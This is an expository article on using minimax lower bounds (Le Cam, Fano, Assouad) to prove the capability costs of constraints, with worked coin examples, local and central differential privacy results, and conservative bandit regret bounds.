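# Can information-theoretic lower bounds show unavoidable capability costs of safety constraints?

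## What a minimax lower bound proves

An information-theoretic lower bound proves that no method can do better than a stated level on a stated class of problems, because the available data do not contain enough information. Statisticians use these bounds to work out how much data an estimate needs. They have also applied them to privacy, to show that any procedure that hides individual records to a given degree loses at least a given amount of accuracy.

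Safety constraints on AI systems seem suited to the same kind of analysis. A safety constraint is a rule that limits what a system sees or does in order to prevent harm. For example, it may require people to approve some of the system's decisions, require the system to stay close to familiar behaviour while it learns, or forbid certain actions. Such rules may make a system less capable. Researchers usually measure the loss by applying one safety method to one model and recording the drop in performance, often called the safety tax. That experiment doesn't show whether a better method would have avoided the drop. A lower bound could, because it covers every method. But people can easily conclude more from a lower bound than its proof supports.

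### Minimax risk

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate how often a coin lands heads. She tosses it n times, names a number, and scores herself by the squared distance between that number and the truth. The risk of her method on that coin is her average score over many repetitions of the whole exercise. The minimax risk of the task is

minimax risk = inf (over methods) sup (over problems) of the average error.

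The supremum, "sup", is a method's error on the worst problem in the class. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Abraham Wald introduced the criterion in 1945 and tied it to John von Neumann's theory of games. In this game, the statistician commits to a method, and an opponent who knows the method then picks the coin.

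The supremum rules out methods tailored to one case. Someone who always answers "one half" without tossing the coin has zero error on a fair coin but a large error on a coin with two heads. The infimum ranges over all algorithms, including ones no real computer could run, so no cleverer algorithm can do better than the bound. Averaging over the tosses prevents a lucky run from counting as good performance.

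A lower bound on minimax risk means that every method does badly on at least one problem in the class, possibly a different problem for each method. A method may still do well on many or most of the others, as Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. The minimax risk also depends on the class. If the statistician learns beforehand that the coin is nearly fair, the class shrinks, and the minimax risk either stays the same or falls.

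### How data tell two problems apart

Nobody can check every method one by one, so the proofs find two or more problems that call for different answers but produce nearly the same data, according to some measure of similarity. Any method must then confuse these problems some of the time.

The total variation (TV) between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 55% of the time, the TV between their distributions for a single toss is 0.05. When two distributions are equally likely to be the true one, the best possible rule for guessing which it is from one draw errs with probability (1 − TV)/2.

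Its drawback is that it does not add up neatly over repeated tosses. KL divergence does. For distributions P and Q,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

which is the average strength of evidence for P over Q when P is true. It is zero only when the two are identical, and it is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For n independent tosses it is simply n times the value for one toss. Pinsker's inequality then leads back to total variation: TV ≤ √(KL/2). So the usual routine is to compute KL for one observation, multiply by n, and convert.

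The mutual information between two random quantities is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from what it would be if they were independent. With base-2 logarithms, it measures in bits how much one tells us about the other. If we pick one of the two coins at random and toss it once, the result gives about 0.0018 bits of information about which coin it was.

The last tool is the data processing inequality. Let U be an unknown, X the data about it, and Y anything computed from X alone, with or without added randomness. Then the mutual information between U and Y is at most that between U and X. In the words of *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021), "no post-processing of X can increase the information about U."

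Under a strong data processing inequality, at most a share η of the information survives, with η below 1. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) covers this contraction for total variation, KL divergence and mutual information, and its running example is a channel that flips bits at random. A faulty sensor that records the wrong face on 25% of coin tosses is such a channel. With this sensor, the 55% coin shows heads in 52.5% of records and the fair coin still in 50%, so the gap between them is halved. KL divergence between similar coins grows with the square of the gap, so η is one quarter, and telling the coins apart takes about four times as many tosses.

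### Two coins, worked through

Le Cam's two-point method is the oldest and simplest of the classical techniques. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025), a set of lecture notes, applies it to biased coins as follows.

Take two coins whose heads probabilities lie 2δ apart. Any method for estimating the probability can serve as a method for guessing the coin: make the estimate, then choose whichever coin is closer to it. If the guess is wrong, the estimate must have been at least δ from the truth, so the squared error was at least δ². The worst-case risk is therefore at least δ² times the smallest error probability that any guessing rule can achieve. Put in the total variation and then Pinsker's inequality, and

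minimax risk ≥ (δ²/2) × (1 − TV over n tosses) ≥ (δ²/2) × (1 − √(n·KL/2)).

For the 55% and 50% coins, δ is 0.025 and the KL divergence of one toss is 0.0050. Over 100 tosses the divergence is 0.50, so the total variation is at most about 0.50, and every guessing rule is wrong at least about a quarter of the time. (The best rule, which calls the coin biased on 53 or more heads, is wrong about 31% of the time.) The minimax squared error with 100 tosses is therefore at least 0.025² × 0.25, or about 0.00016.

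The person writing the proof chooses δ. Moving the coins further apart increases the error from mistaking one for the other, but also makes them easier to distinguish. Setting δ near 1/(4√n) balances these effects and gives a lower bound of about 1/(64n) for any number of tosses n. The plain average of the tosses has squared error at most 1/(4n). Statisticians call this a matching upper bound because it equals the lower bound up to a constant factor, here 16. Together, the two bounds show that the smallest error any method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

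*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-point bound on the probability of error in telling these two coins apart after n tosses. That probability is at least the larger of ¼e^(−n·KL) and ½(1 − √(n·KL/2)). Solving for n gives the minimum number of tosses, shown in the middle column below. The right-hand column approximates the number needed by the best rule, which is to count heads.

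| Tolerated chance of error | Tosses needed according to the bound | Tosses the best rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | at least 100 | about 180 |
| 10% | at least 256 | about 650 |
| 1% | at least 643 | about 2,150 |

Halving the gap between the coins roughly quadruples every number. The bound gets that scaling right, but its constant is off by a factor of two or three, which is quite good for this kind of proof. Slivkins's shorter argument for the 1% case, meant for teaching, shows only that more than 25 tosses are necessary for these coins. Both bounds are correct, but the size of a lower bound depends on the proof as well as on the problem.

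### Many hypotheses, many choices

Two coins are enough when the unknown is a single number. For more complex unknowns, proofs use a larger hard family, which is a set of nearly indistinguishable problems chosen so that every method fails on at least one.

Fano's method uses M problems whose correct answers all lie at least 2δ apart. Draw one of them at random and call it V. Identifying V takes log₂ M bits, and by the data processing inequality no estimator can get more bits about V than the data X contain. With squared error as the score,

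minimax risk ≥ δ² × [1 − (I(V; X) + 1)/log₂ M],

where I(V; X) is the mutual information in bits. If there are 1,024 candidates and the data carry 4 bits about which one is true, then any method picks the wrong one at least half the time, since 1 − (4 + 1)/10 is one half. Researchers use Fano's method when the unknown has many dimensions, because the number of well-separated candidates then grows very fast.

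Assouad's method suits errors that add up over separate yes-or-no choices. Each problem in the family corresponds to a string of d binary answers, and each wrong answer costs at least 2δ (here in whatever units the score uses). Then

minimax risk ≥ δ × Σ (1 − TVⱼ), summed over the d choices,

where TVⱼ is the total variation between the data when answer j is yes and when it is no, averaged over the other answers. With ten coins, each either the 50% or the 55% kind, and 100 tosses of each, every method gets at least about 2.5 of the ten wrong on average.

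### Capability cost

The capability cost of a constraint is the best performance achievable without it minus the best achievable with it, on the same task and the same measure. When performance is measured by error, this cost is the minimax risk with the constraint minus the minimax risk without it. The difference is never negative, because every method that obeys the constraint is also available without it. A proved lower bound on this difference shows that the capability cost is at least that large.

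Subtracting a lower bound on one risk from a lower bound on the other does not give a lower bound on the difference between the risks. For example, a constraint that forbids nothing leaves the two-coin problem unchanged. Slivkins's argument shows that the unconstrained problem needs more than 25 tosses, and the sharper bound shows that the "constrained" one needs at least 643. Subtracting would attribute 618 extra tosses to the constraint, but the whole difference comes from one proof being tighter than the other.

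A valid floor on the capability lost to a constraint needs both a lower bound on the error with the constraint and a method with a proven upper bound on its error without it.

capability cost ≥ (lower bound with the constraint) − (guaranteed error without it)

Suppose a rule lets the learner see 100 tosses only through the faulty sensor, which records the wrong face 45% of the time. A fair coin shows heads in 50% of the records, and a coin with two heads shows heads in 55%. These are the same figures as before, so any method confuses the two coins about a quarter of the time or more. But the true probabilities of heads are now 0.5 apart, so δ is 0.25 and the squared error is at least 0.25² × 0.25, about 0.0156. Without the sensor, the plain average guarantees a squared error of at most 0.0025. The rule therefore raises the squared error by at least 0.013, whatever method the learner uses.

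If the sensor errs only 25% of the time, the same argument gives a lower bound of about 0.0006. This is less than 0.0025, so the argument is too loose to prove any cost, even though the sensor still does harm.

Published lower bounds often leave their constants unspecified, so comparing them with what is achievable without the constraint depends on rates. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) gives a lower bound on the error of estimating a mean from privatised data. When the data have finite variance, this bound shrinks like 1/√n, while the guaranteed error of the ordinary average shrinks like 1/n. With enough data, the lower bound exceeds that guarantee whatever the constants are, so privatising the data must increase the worst-case error. If both had shrunk like 1/n, the constants would have determined whether the bound proved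 any increase.

### Where a constraint acts

A constraint can limit what the learner observes. Han (2021) models this case as a channel, chosen from a permitted set, that takes in the data X and outputs Y, and the learner sees only Y. The sensor is one such channel, and a rule that hides personal records or allows only a few bits per message is another. The proofs rely mainly on strong data processing inequalities. More data usually makes up for the loss, so the loss is easiest to state as the factor by which the sample size must grow.

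A constraint can also limit what the learner may do during learning, which matters when it gathers its own evidence by acting. If a safety rule lets it try the unfamiliar coin in only one round out of ten, the bound of 643 tosses becomes at least 6,430 rounds, even though it sees every toss clearly. Such a learner can be scored on its regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with a stated benchmark policy, or on the quality of its final decision. The choice of score matters because limiting how often the learner tries a bad option can reduce regret but delay the final decision. The amount of evidence also depends on the learner's own choices, so the classical methods must be modified.

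A constraint can also limit which final policies are allowed, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. The cost can then remain even when the learner knows everything. If the statistician may report only one decimal place, her answer for the 55% coin is still off by 0.05 after a million tosses. *Constrained and Localized Forms of Statistical Minimax Theory* (2016) analyses a limit of this type, on the number of bits that may represent the final estimate. Proving such a cost may take no information theory, only a comparison of the best permitted answer with the best answer overall. One safety rule can also act in more than one of these places. Banning an action during both training and use removes both evidence and options, and a bound on the cost of losing the evidence does not include the cost of losing the options.

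## Proofs about privacy, where the method works

Lower-bound proofs have worked better for privacy than for any other constraint. Statisticians have defined privacy exactly, proved lower bounds on the loss of accuracy it causes, and found methods that match many of those bounds up to a constant factor. Privacy limits what the learner observes, so the proofs need little more than the two-coin argument and a strong data processing inequality.

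### Randomised response and local privacy

Suppose a health agency wants to know what share of people use an illegal drug. If it asks them directly, many will lie or refuse to answer. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a remedy called randomised response. Each person privately draws a random number, which determines whether they give the true answer or the opposite one. The agency cannot tell whether a given answer is true, so a "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it.

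The agency knows the probability q of a true answer, so it can correct the total. If the real share of users is θ, the expected share of "yes" answers is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)θ. The agency subtracts 1 − q from the share it observes and divides by 2q − 1. Moving q closer to one half gives users more privacy, but it also makes 2q − 1 very small, and dividing by it magnifies the sampling noise and makes the estimate less accurate.

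Local differential privacy turns this idea into a general definition. A channel that turns a person's data x into a report Z satisfies it at level ε if, for every two possible data values x and x′ and every set S of reports,

P(Z in S | x) ≤ e^ε × P(Z in S | x′).

At ε = 0 the report is unrelated to the data, and a larger ε means weaker privacy. Privacy is "local" when people randomise their own data before handing anything over, so they need not trust the statistician. By the data processing inequality, nothing the statistician computes afterwards can recover the information the channel removed.

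Randomised response satisfies the definition when people answer truthfully with probability q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 but only 52.5% at ε = 0.1. The faulty sensor that recorded the wrong face on 25% of coin tosses was also an example of randomised response, with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Duchi and colleagues describe the protection in terms of guessing. If a person is equally likely to hold either of two values, anyone who guesses which one from the report is wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 47.5% at ε = 0.1.

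### The contraction theorem

The main inequality comes from Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*. Let P₁ and P₂ be two distributions from which the data might come, and let M₁ and M₂ be the corresponding distributions of the reports. Every channel that is locally private at level ε then satisfies

KL(M₁, M₂) + KL(M₂, M₁) ≤ min{4, e^(2ε)} × (e^ε − 1)² × TV(P₁, P₂)².

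The proof is short. Fix one possible report z. Privacy keeps the channel's probabilities of producing z from different data values within a factor e^ε of each other. Replacing P₁ by P₂ moves only a share TV of the data's probability, so the probability of z changes by at most (e^ε − 1) × TV × m(z), where m(z) is the smallest of the channel's probabilities for z. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of z is at most this change divided by the smaller of them. Since neither is below m(z), the logarithm is at most (e^ε − 1) × TV. The left-hand side of the theorem is the sum, over all reports, of the change times the logarithm. The values m(z) add up to at most 1, which leaves (e^ε − 1)² × TV². (The factor min{4, e^(2ε)} comes from a rougher estimate in the published proof and affects only the constants.)

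An earlier inequality by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had no total variation term. That term matters because a hard family consists of nearly identical problems, and the theorem shows that private reports from such problems are even more alike than the raw data. The theorem also holds when the raw data would fully distinguish two problems. For example, one toss distinguishes a coin with two heads from a coin with two tails, and their KL divergence is infinite, but the divergence between private reports of that toss is always finite.

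For the fair coin and the 55% coin at ε = 0.1, the theorem caps the divergence of one private report at about 0.000034, compared with 0.0050 for a raw toss. Under the two-point bound, telling the coins apart with a 1% chance of error takes at least 643 raw tosses, or at least about 95,000 private reports. The best rule for raw tosses needs about 2,150 of them, while randomised response needs about 870,000 private reports.

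### Effective sample size

The caps for individual reports add up over n people, even if the agency adapts each question to earlier answers. For ε up to 23/35, or about 0.66, (e^ε − 1)² is at most 2ε². Applying Pinsker's inequality twice then gives a private version of Le Cam's bound:

private minimax risk ≥ (δ²/2) × (1 − √(2ε²n·KL)).

Without privacy, the quantity under the root was n·KL/2. The private bound is therefore the ordinary bound with n replaced by 4ε²n. Duchi and colleagues describe this as reducing the effective sample size from n to at most 4ε²n. At ε = 0.1, a sample of 10,000 people has an effective size of at most 400.

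Randomised response does worse than that. With 10,000 people and ε = 0.1, its squared error can reach about 0.010, a typical error of ten percentage points. A survey of 25 people who all told the truth would do equally well. The formula's 400 and this 25 are both proportional to ε²n, so the theory has the scaling right, but the constants differ by a factor of 16. Because of its constant, the simple formula shows no loss at ε = 0.5, where 4ε²n equals n, although randomised response at that level still makes each person worth only about 6% of a truthful respondent.

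*Geometrizing rates of convergence under local differential privacy constraints* (2018) shows that the scaling holds well beyond coins. For small ε, the effective sample size falls to n(e^ε − 1)² across a large class of estimation problems. The paper also gives a general way to construct private procedures that reach the best possible rate when the target is a bounded linear function of the unknown distribution, such as the mean of a bounded quantity.

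### When privacy changes the rate

Privacy can slow the rate at which error shrinks as people are added, not just multiply the number of people needed by a fixed factor. For estimating the mean of data whose average squared value is at most 1, the best guaranteed squared error is of order 1/n without privacy and 1/√(nε²) under local privacy. Halving the squared error therefore takes four times as many people under local privacy, instead of twice as many.

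Duchi and colleagues prove this with a pair of problems in which nearly everyone's value is zero. With a small probability r, a person's value is instead 1/√r in one problem and −1/√r in the other. The average squared value is 1 in both, and the means are √r and −√r. With raw data, a single nonzero value reveals which problem is the true one, and about 1/r people are enough to find one. With n people, the problems are therefore hard to tell apart only while r is about 1/n or less, and confusing them produces a squared error of about r. The total variation between the problems is also r, so by the contraction theorem a private report carries information of order ε²r², far less than a raw value does. The problems then stay hard to tell apart until r reaches about 1/√(nε²), and the squared error rises to about the same size.

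The proof gives a lower bound on error of about 0.044/√(nε²). For 10,000 people at ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.0044, while the ordinary average, without privacy, guarantees an error of at most 0.0001. The capability cost of privacy is therefore at least 0.0043, whatever mechanism the agency uses.

A simple mechanism reaches the same rate. Each person clips their value to a range that widens slowly as n grows, then adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has exponentially shrinking tails. The statistician averages the results. But the guarantee proved for this mechanism is only 0.9 in the example. The proofs establish the exact rate but leave the constant uncertain by a factor of about 200.

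Privacy also greatly reduces accuracy on real data with a few large values. Duchi and colleagues estimated the mean 2010 salary of 252,540 University of California employees from random halves of the payroll. The true mean was $39,531, and the average error without privacy was $82. With the clipping mechanism, the error was $2,373 at ε = 1, about 6% of the mean, and $11,849 at ε = 0.1. They chose the clipping level with hindsight, so an agency choosing it in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

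### Many dimensions, and a better mechanism

If each person holds a d-dimensional vector of length at most 1, the raw average has squared error at most 1/n, whatever d is. With local privacy and channels fixed in advance, the best possible error is of order d/(nε²), so the effective sample size is of order ε²n/d. With 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, 10,000 people give an effective sample size of one, up to a constant factor.

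The table collects the rates that Duchi and colleagues prove for several problems, leaving out constants.

| Quantity to estimate | Squared error without privacy | Squared error with local privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of values between −1 and 1 | 1/n | 1/(nε²) |
| Mean of values with finite variance | 1/n | 1/√(nε²) |
| Mean of d-dimensional vectors of length at most 1 | 1/n | d/(nε²) |
| Mean vector with one nonzero entry out of d | (ln d)/n | (d ln d)/(nε²) |
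| Density curve with bounded slope | 1/n^(2/3) | 1/√(nε²) |

The fourth row shows the largest change. Without privacy, a statistician can find one nonzero entry even when there are far more entries than people, but local privacy with channels fixed in advance makes this impossible once the number of entries (d) is as large as the number of people (n).

Adding Laplace noise to a single number was as good as any mechanism up to a constant, but this is not true for vectors. Hiding a whole vector with Laplace noise requires variance of order d/ε² in each of its d entries, so the total noise variance per person is of order d²/ε². The resulting error is of order d²/(nε²), d times the lower bound.

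The mechanism that matches the lower bound is a form of randomised response for vectors. It first rounds the person's vector at random to a full-length vector in the same or opposite direction, with probabilities that keep the average correct. It then picks a random point on a larger sphere, from the half facing the rounded vector with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and from the other half otherwise. The sphere's radius is of order √d/ε, so the total noise per person is of order d/ε² instead of d²/ε².

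Duchi and colleagues compared Laplace noise with the optimal mechanism on data about drug use. They generated individual records that matched published counts for 27 drugs across 959,715 emergency-department visits in 2004. They then used each method 100 times, at ε = 0.5, to estimate the share of visits involving each drug from samples of up to 600,000 records. The version of the optimal mechanism they used is for records whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. Even its worst runs were more accurate than the best runs with Laplace noise.

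In their introduction, they describe the gain as a roughly fivefold reduction in mean-squared error. In their description of the experiment, they instead give a factor of about √27, or 5, in the average size of the largest error, which would mean a much larger gain in squared terms. On either reading, much of the accuracy that people had been giving up for privacy was lost because they used Laplace noise. A researcher who had measured only the standard mechanism would have attributed the whole loss to privacy.

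### A trusted curator

Local privacy assumes that people trust nobody with their raw data. In the central model, a trusted curator holds all the records and adds noise only to what it publishes. Central differential privacy requires that, for any two data sets that differ in one person's record, the probability of any set of published results under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance γ (most papers call it δ). This is also the usual definition for privately trained neural networks.

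The central model is much more accurate because the curator adds noise only once. Suppose 10,000 people each hold a yes-or-no answer and ε is 0.1. One person can change the overall share of "yes" answers by at most 1/10,000, so a little Laplace noise is enough to hide that person. This noise adds only 0.000002 to the squared error, while sampling alone can add 0.000025. With randomised response, the squared error is about 0.010 because each person adds their own noise.

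Cai, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *The Cost of Privacy*, define that cost in the same way as the capability cost above. For the mean of d-dimensional data with light tails and spread σ, they prove a floor of order

σ² × [d/n + d² ln(1/γ)/(n²ε²)].

The first term is the ordinary statistical error, and the second is the error due to privacy. The second divided by the first is d ln(1/γ)/(nε²), so the privacy term dominates in small samples and becomes negligible by comparison once n is far above d ln(1/γ)/ε². With 100 dimensions, ε = 0.5 and γ = 10⁻⁸, and ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at about 7,400 people. With a million people, the privacy term is less than 1% of the statistical one. Under local privacy, the error would remain of order d/ε² times the non-private error, a factor of 400 in this example, however many people took part.

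The proof needs a different idea because the curator sees the data directly, not through a channel. Cai and colleagues build on tracing attacks, which try to detect from a published estimate whether a particular person's record was in the data. If the estimate is too accurate, the attack succeeds, so the estimate cannot be private. Their upper bound comes from a procedure that clips each coordinate, averages, and adds Gaussian noise. This bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor when the data are bounded, and up to a logarithmic factor otherwise.

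### Any limit on the channel

The local argument also applies to constraints other than privacy. *Unified Lower Bounds for Interactive High-Dimensional Estimation under Information Constraints* (Acharya, Canonne and colleagues, 2020) covers any constraint that can be written as a set of permitted channels. Each person picks a channel from the set, possibly after seeing all earlier messages, and passes their data through it. For privacy, the set contains every channel that meets the definition at level ε. For a communication limit, it contains every channel whose output is at most ℓ bits.

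Their hard family follows Assouad's method. It has k yes-or-no choices, each of which changes the data distribution by a relative amount of at most a, and the changes for different choices are uncorrelated. For n people the theorem gives

(average of TVⱼ over the k choices)² ≤ 7a²nL/k,

where L measures how much a permitted channel can reveal. To compute L for one channel, take each possible message and consider its probability given the data. Divide the variance of that probability, as the data vary, by its average, and add up the results over all messages. L is the largest total for any permitted channel and any problem in the family. If the messages do not depend on the data, the total is zero.

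To prove a lower bound for a new constraint, a researcher therefore only has to bound L. Local privacy keeps each message's probability within a fraction e^ε − 1 of its average, so L is at most (e^ε − 1)². With ℓ-bit messages, L is at most 2^ℓ. If the number of people, n, is below k/(28a²L), the average total variation is at most one half. Assouad's bound then keeps the risk at δk/2 or more, where 2δ is the loss from each wrong choice. Halving L doubles the number of people needed before the risk can fall below this bound.

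Acharya, Canonne and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Inference under Information Constraints*, show how privacy and communication limits raise the number of people needed to learn how a population is distributed over K categories, to within a total variation distance of τ. Without a constraint, the number is of order K/τ². Local privacy with ε at most 1 multiplies it by K/ε², and limiting each person's message to ℓ bits multiplies it by K/2^ℓ, both up to constants. With 1,000 categories, one-bit messages raise the requirement about 500-fold, and privacy at ε = 1 raises it about 1,000-fold. Ten bits are enough to name any of the categories, so a ten-bit limit does not raise the requirement. Known protocols match both lower bounds up to constants.

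### What made privacy tractable

Four things made these results possible: an exact definition of the constraint, a contraction inequality, an agreed loss, and matching methods.

The exact definition of privacy fixes the set of permitted channels before the proof begins, so the lower bound applies even to mechanisms nobody has invented yet. A different definition can give a different bound. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, study pointwise maximal leakage, which limits how much a report can help an adversary guess something about a person. They require this protection only when no data value is too rare, and they find that the need for extra samples can then disappear.

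For example, suppose at least a quarter of the population holds each answer to a yes-or-no question. Hearing a truthful answer raises an observer's probability for that answer by at most a factor of 4, so people can always tell the truth and still meet this definition at ε = ln 4. Local differential privacy forbids always telling the truth at every finite ε. The weaker definition removes the capability loss because it permits more, and we can't use a lower bound to decide whether what it permits is private enough. Grosse and colleagues observe that many deployments of local privacy give users weak protection because they use a large ε, probably because a small one wastes too much data.

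A contraction inequality turns the definition of privacy into a limit on information, but it has to cover everything the participants may do. When each person can choose a channel after seeing earlier messages, the messages become correlated. Acharya and colleagues found gaps in several published proofs that claimed to cover this case. They proved that such interaction does not reduce the order of the number of people needed to learn a distribution under privacy or communication limits. Interaction does help for some other constraints and tasks. With one set of channels they constructed, testing whether a distribution is uniform takes on the order of K/τ² people when everyone chooses a channel in advance, but only K^(3/4)/τ² when people can choose after seeing earlier messages.

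The loss must be agreed on because, on the same data, privacy can seem to reduce accuracy a lot or hardly at all, depending on how error is measured. On the California salaries at ε = 1, the private estimate of the mean was off by $2,373 on average. Duchi and colleagues also estimated the median privately, and scored an estimate by its average distance from everyone's salary. By that measure, the private estimate was less than $1 worse than the true median, while a similar method without privacy was about $0.25 worse. The mean and median results can't be compared directly because they use different measures, but each problem has its own lower bound and a method that matches it.

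When a method's guarantee matches the lower bound, we can tell how much of a measured loss a better mechanism could remove. Duchi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of 190,000 Chinese blog posts the authorities had censored, using the presence or absence of 458 words. Its error rate was 25.6% without privacy. At ε = 1, it was 50% with Laplace noise and 44.3% with the optimal mechanism. Labelling every post "uncensored" would have given an error rate of about 47%. For logistic regression, the type of model they used, the optimal mechanism's guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. A better mechanism might improve that constant, or do better on easier data, but in the worst case its error must still grow as fast with the number of words and with 1/ε.

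## Proofs about cautious exploration and strict safety constraints

Rules of caution limit what a learner does as it learns, rather than what it sees, as privacy does. Researchers have proved lower bounds for learners that must never fall far behind a known, acceptable policy, and for learners whose final policy must meet a safety threshold. Most of these bounds concern extra learning time, which may be negligible or enormous depending on how much slack the rule leaves.

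### Exploring on a budget

The simplest model of learning by acting is the bandit problem. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it, learning nothing about the others. Its regret is measured against always playing the best arm. A standard algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), keeps a range of plausible values for each arm's mean reward and plays the arm whose range has the highest upper end. A rarely tried arm has a wide range, so UCB tries every arm early on, including the worst ones.

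Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. The current page is the baseline policy, with mean reward μ₀, and there are K alternatives. After every round t, the mean rewards of the pages shown so far must add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where here α = 0.1.

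The learner's budget is the amount by which its total reward exceeds this minimum. Each round of the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each round of an alternative with mean μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀. If α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5, the baseline adds 0.05 and an arm that gives no reward subtracts 0.45. The learner therefore needs nine rounds of the baseline for each trial of an arm it knows nothing about.

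Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

1. It computes a range of plausible means for each alternative from the rewards so far.
2. It picks the arm whose range reaches highest, as UCB would.
3. It works out what the budget would be after playing that arm if every alternative's mean were at the bottom of its range.
4. If this pessimistic budget is at least zero, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

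The constraint holds in every round as long as the true means stay inside their ranges, and the user can make the probability that they do as close to 1 as desired. The basic version requires μ₀ as an input, but a modified version that estimates μ₀ has regret of the same order.

Wu and colleagues compare this with a naive algorithm, BudgetFirst, which plays only the baseline until it has built up enough budget to cover the worst regret UCB could suffer over the whole run, then switches to UCB. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that regret is of order √(Kn) over n rounds, so building the budget takes about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds. With ten alternatives and a million rounds, BudgetFirst would play the baseline for about 63,000 rounds before trying anything new. Playing the baseline first multiplies its regret by up to 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here.

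For Conservative UCB, the penalty is added instead. Its regret is at most of order √(KnL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L is a logarithmic factor and the second term is the penalty. If an alternative is worse than the baseline and lies Δ below the best arm, the learner needs about L/Δ² trials to rule it out, and those trials drain at most about L/Δ from the budget. Restoring that takes about L/(Δαμ₀) rounds of the baseline, each of which loses at most Δ relative to the best arm. The Δs cancel, so each such alternative adds about L/(αμ₀) to the regret. Once the learner has ruled out the bad arms, the arms it still plays keep the budget growing, and it no longer needs the baseline.

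This is a worst case. If the baseline is only 0.01 below the best arm and the other alternatives are 0.2 below the best arm, each of those alternatives adds about one fortieth of the maximum, because the learner rules them out quickly and loses little while it plays the baseline.

### The lower bound

The lower-bound theorem fixes α, μ₀ and n, and assumes rewards with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ must be at least √(K/n) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + ½), where e is about 2.718. Suppose an algorithm's expected total reward over the n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀n, whatever the alternatives' means between 0 and 1. Then for some choice of those means its expected regret is at least

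max { K/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(Kn)/√(16e + 8) }.

This lower bound is the larger of two terms, whose denominators contain the constants 51.5 and 7.2. The larger term is at least half the sum of the two, so the bound matches the regret of Conservative UCB up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The hard family has K + 1 problems. In the first, every alternative is worse than the baseline by Δ. In each of the others, a different alternative is better than the baseline by Δ and the rest are worse by Δ. Only plays of that better alternative help distinguish its problem from the first, and each such play contributes a KL divergence of 2Δ². The learner therefore needs at least about 1/(4Δ²) plays of every alternative. In the first problem, each of these plays loses Δ, so testing all K alternatives loses at least about K/(4Δ).

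The constraint allows a total loss of αμ₀n. If Δ is K/(4αμ₀n), testing every alternative would use up the whole allowance, so the learner has to neglect at least one of them. If the neglected arm is the best, the learner loses about Δ in nearly every round. Over n rounds, this adds up to about K/(4αμ₀), so the lower bound on the loss from caution doesn't grow with n.

With ten alternatives, α = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5 and a million rounds, K/(αμ₀) is 200 and √(Kn) is about 3,160. The theorem's constants reduce these to 3.9 and 441, and the larger value, 441, is the lower bound on the penalty. But the proof of the √(Kn) term never uses the safety constraint, so the same bound applies to a learner without it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that caution increases the penalty in this example. Conservative UCB's guarantee, which has a 1% chance of failing, only limits the penalty to about 220,000, far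 above the lower bound.

The caution term dominates the lower bound when α is below about 0.0009. At α = 0.0001, the learner may lose only 50 units of reward over the million rounds. The hard family then has Δ = 0.05, and testing each of the ten alternatives takes 100 plays and loses 5 units, so testing all ten uses up exactly the 50 units allowed. The proved lower bound rises to about 3,900. Whether an unconstrained learner could guarantee less than that depends on constant factors. If α shrinks like n^(−3/4), however, the caution term grows like n^(3/4), which exceeds any guarantee of order √(Kn) once n is large, so caution provably worsens the performance a learner can guarantee.

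For any fixed α, the extra regret per round from the safety constraint approaches zero as the number of rounds n grows. In the example with α = 0.1, a penalty of order 200 averages 0.0002 per round over a million rounds and 0.000002 over a hundred million. The regret per round from ordinary learning falls more slowly, like 1/√n, so over a long run the constraint adds only a small part of the total regret. Wu and colleagues ran simulations with a baseline of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, and found that the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of plain UCB.

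The result assumes that each arm's mean reward stays the same. If an adversary can choose the alternatives' rewards, Wu and colleagues can only guarantee a penalty of at most order K/(αμ₀)², again up to logarithms. They leave open whether this larger penalty is unavoidable or comes from their algorithm or analysis.

### Every round, or only at checkpoints

The lower bound uses the constraint only at the last round, so it applies equally to a learner checked only at the end and one that must comply throughout. The two rules still allow very different behaviour. In the example with α = 0.1, a learner checked only at the end could spend its first 100,000 rounds on an arm with zero reward and still pass if it played the baseline afterwards. Under the running constraint, it would have to play the baseline for nine rounds before it could play that arm once.

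Checking the constraint less often helps the learner in practice. Wu and colleagues also ran Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm by Tor Lattimore that keeps the total above the minimum only at the end. It explored early, broke the running constraint, and had lower regret than Conservative UCB. This advantage doesn't appear in the worst-case theory because it comes from constant and logarithmic factors.

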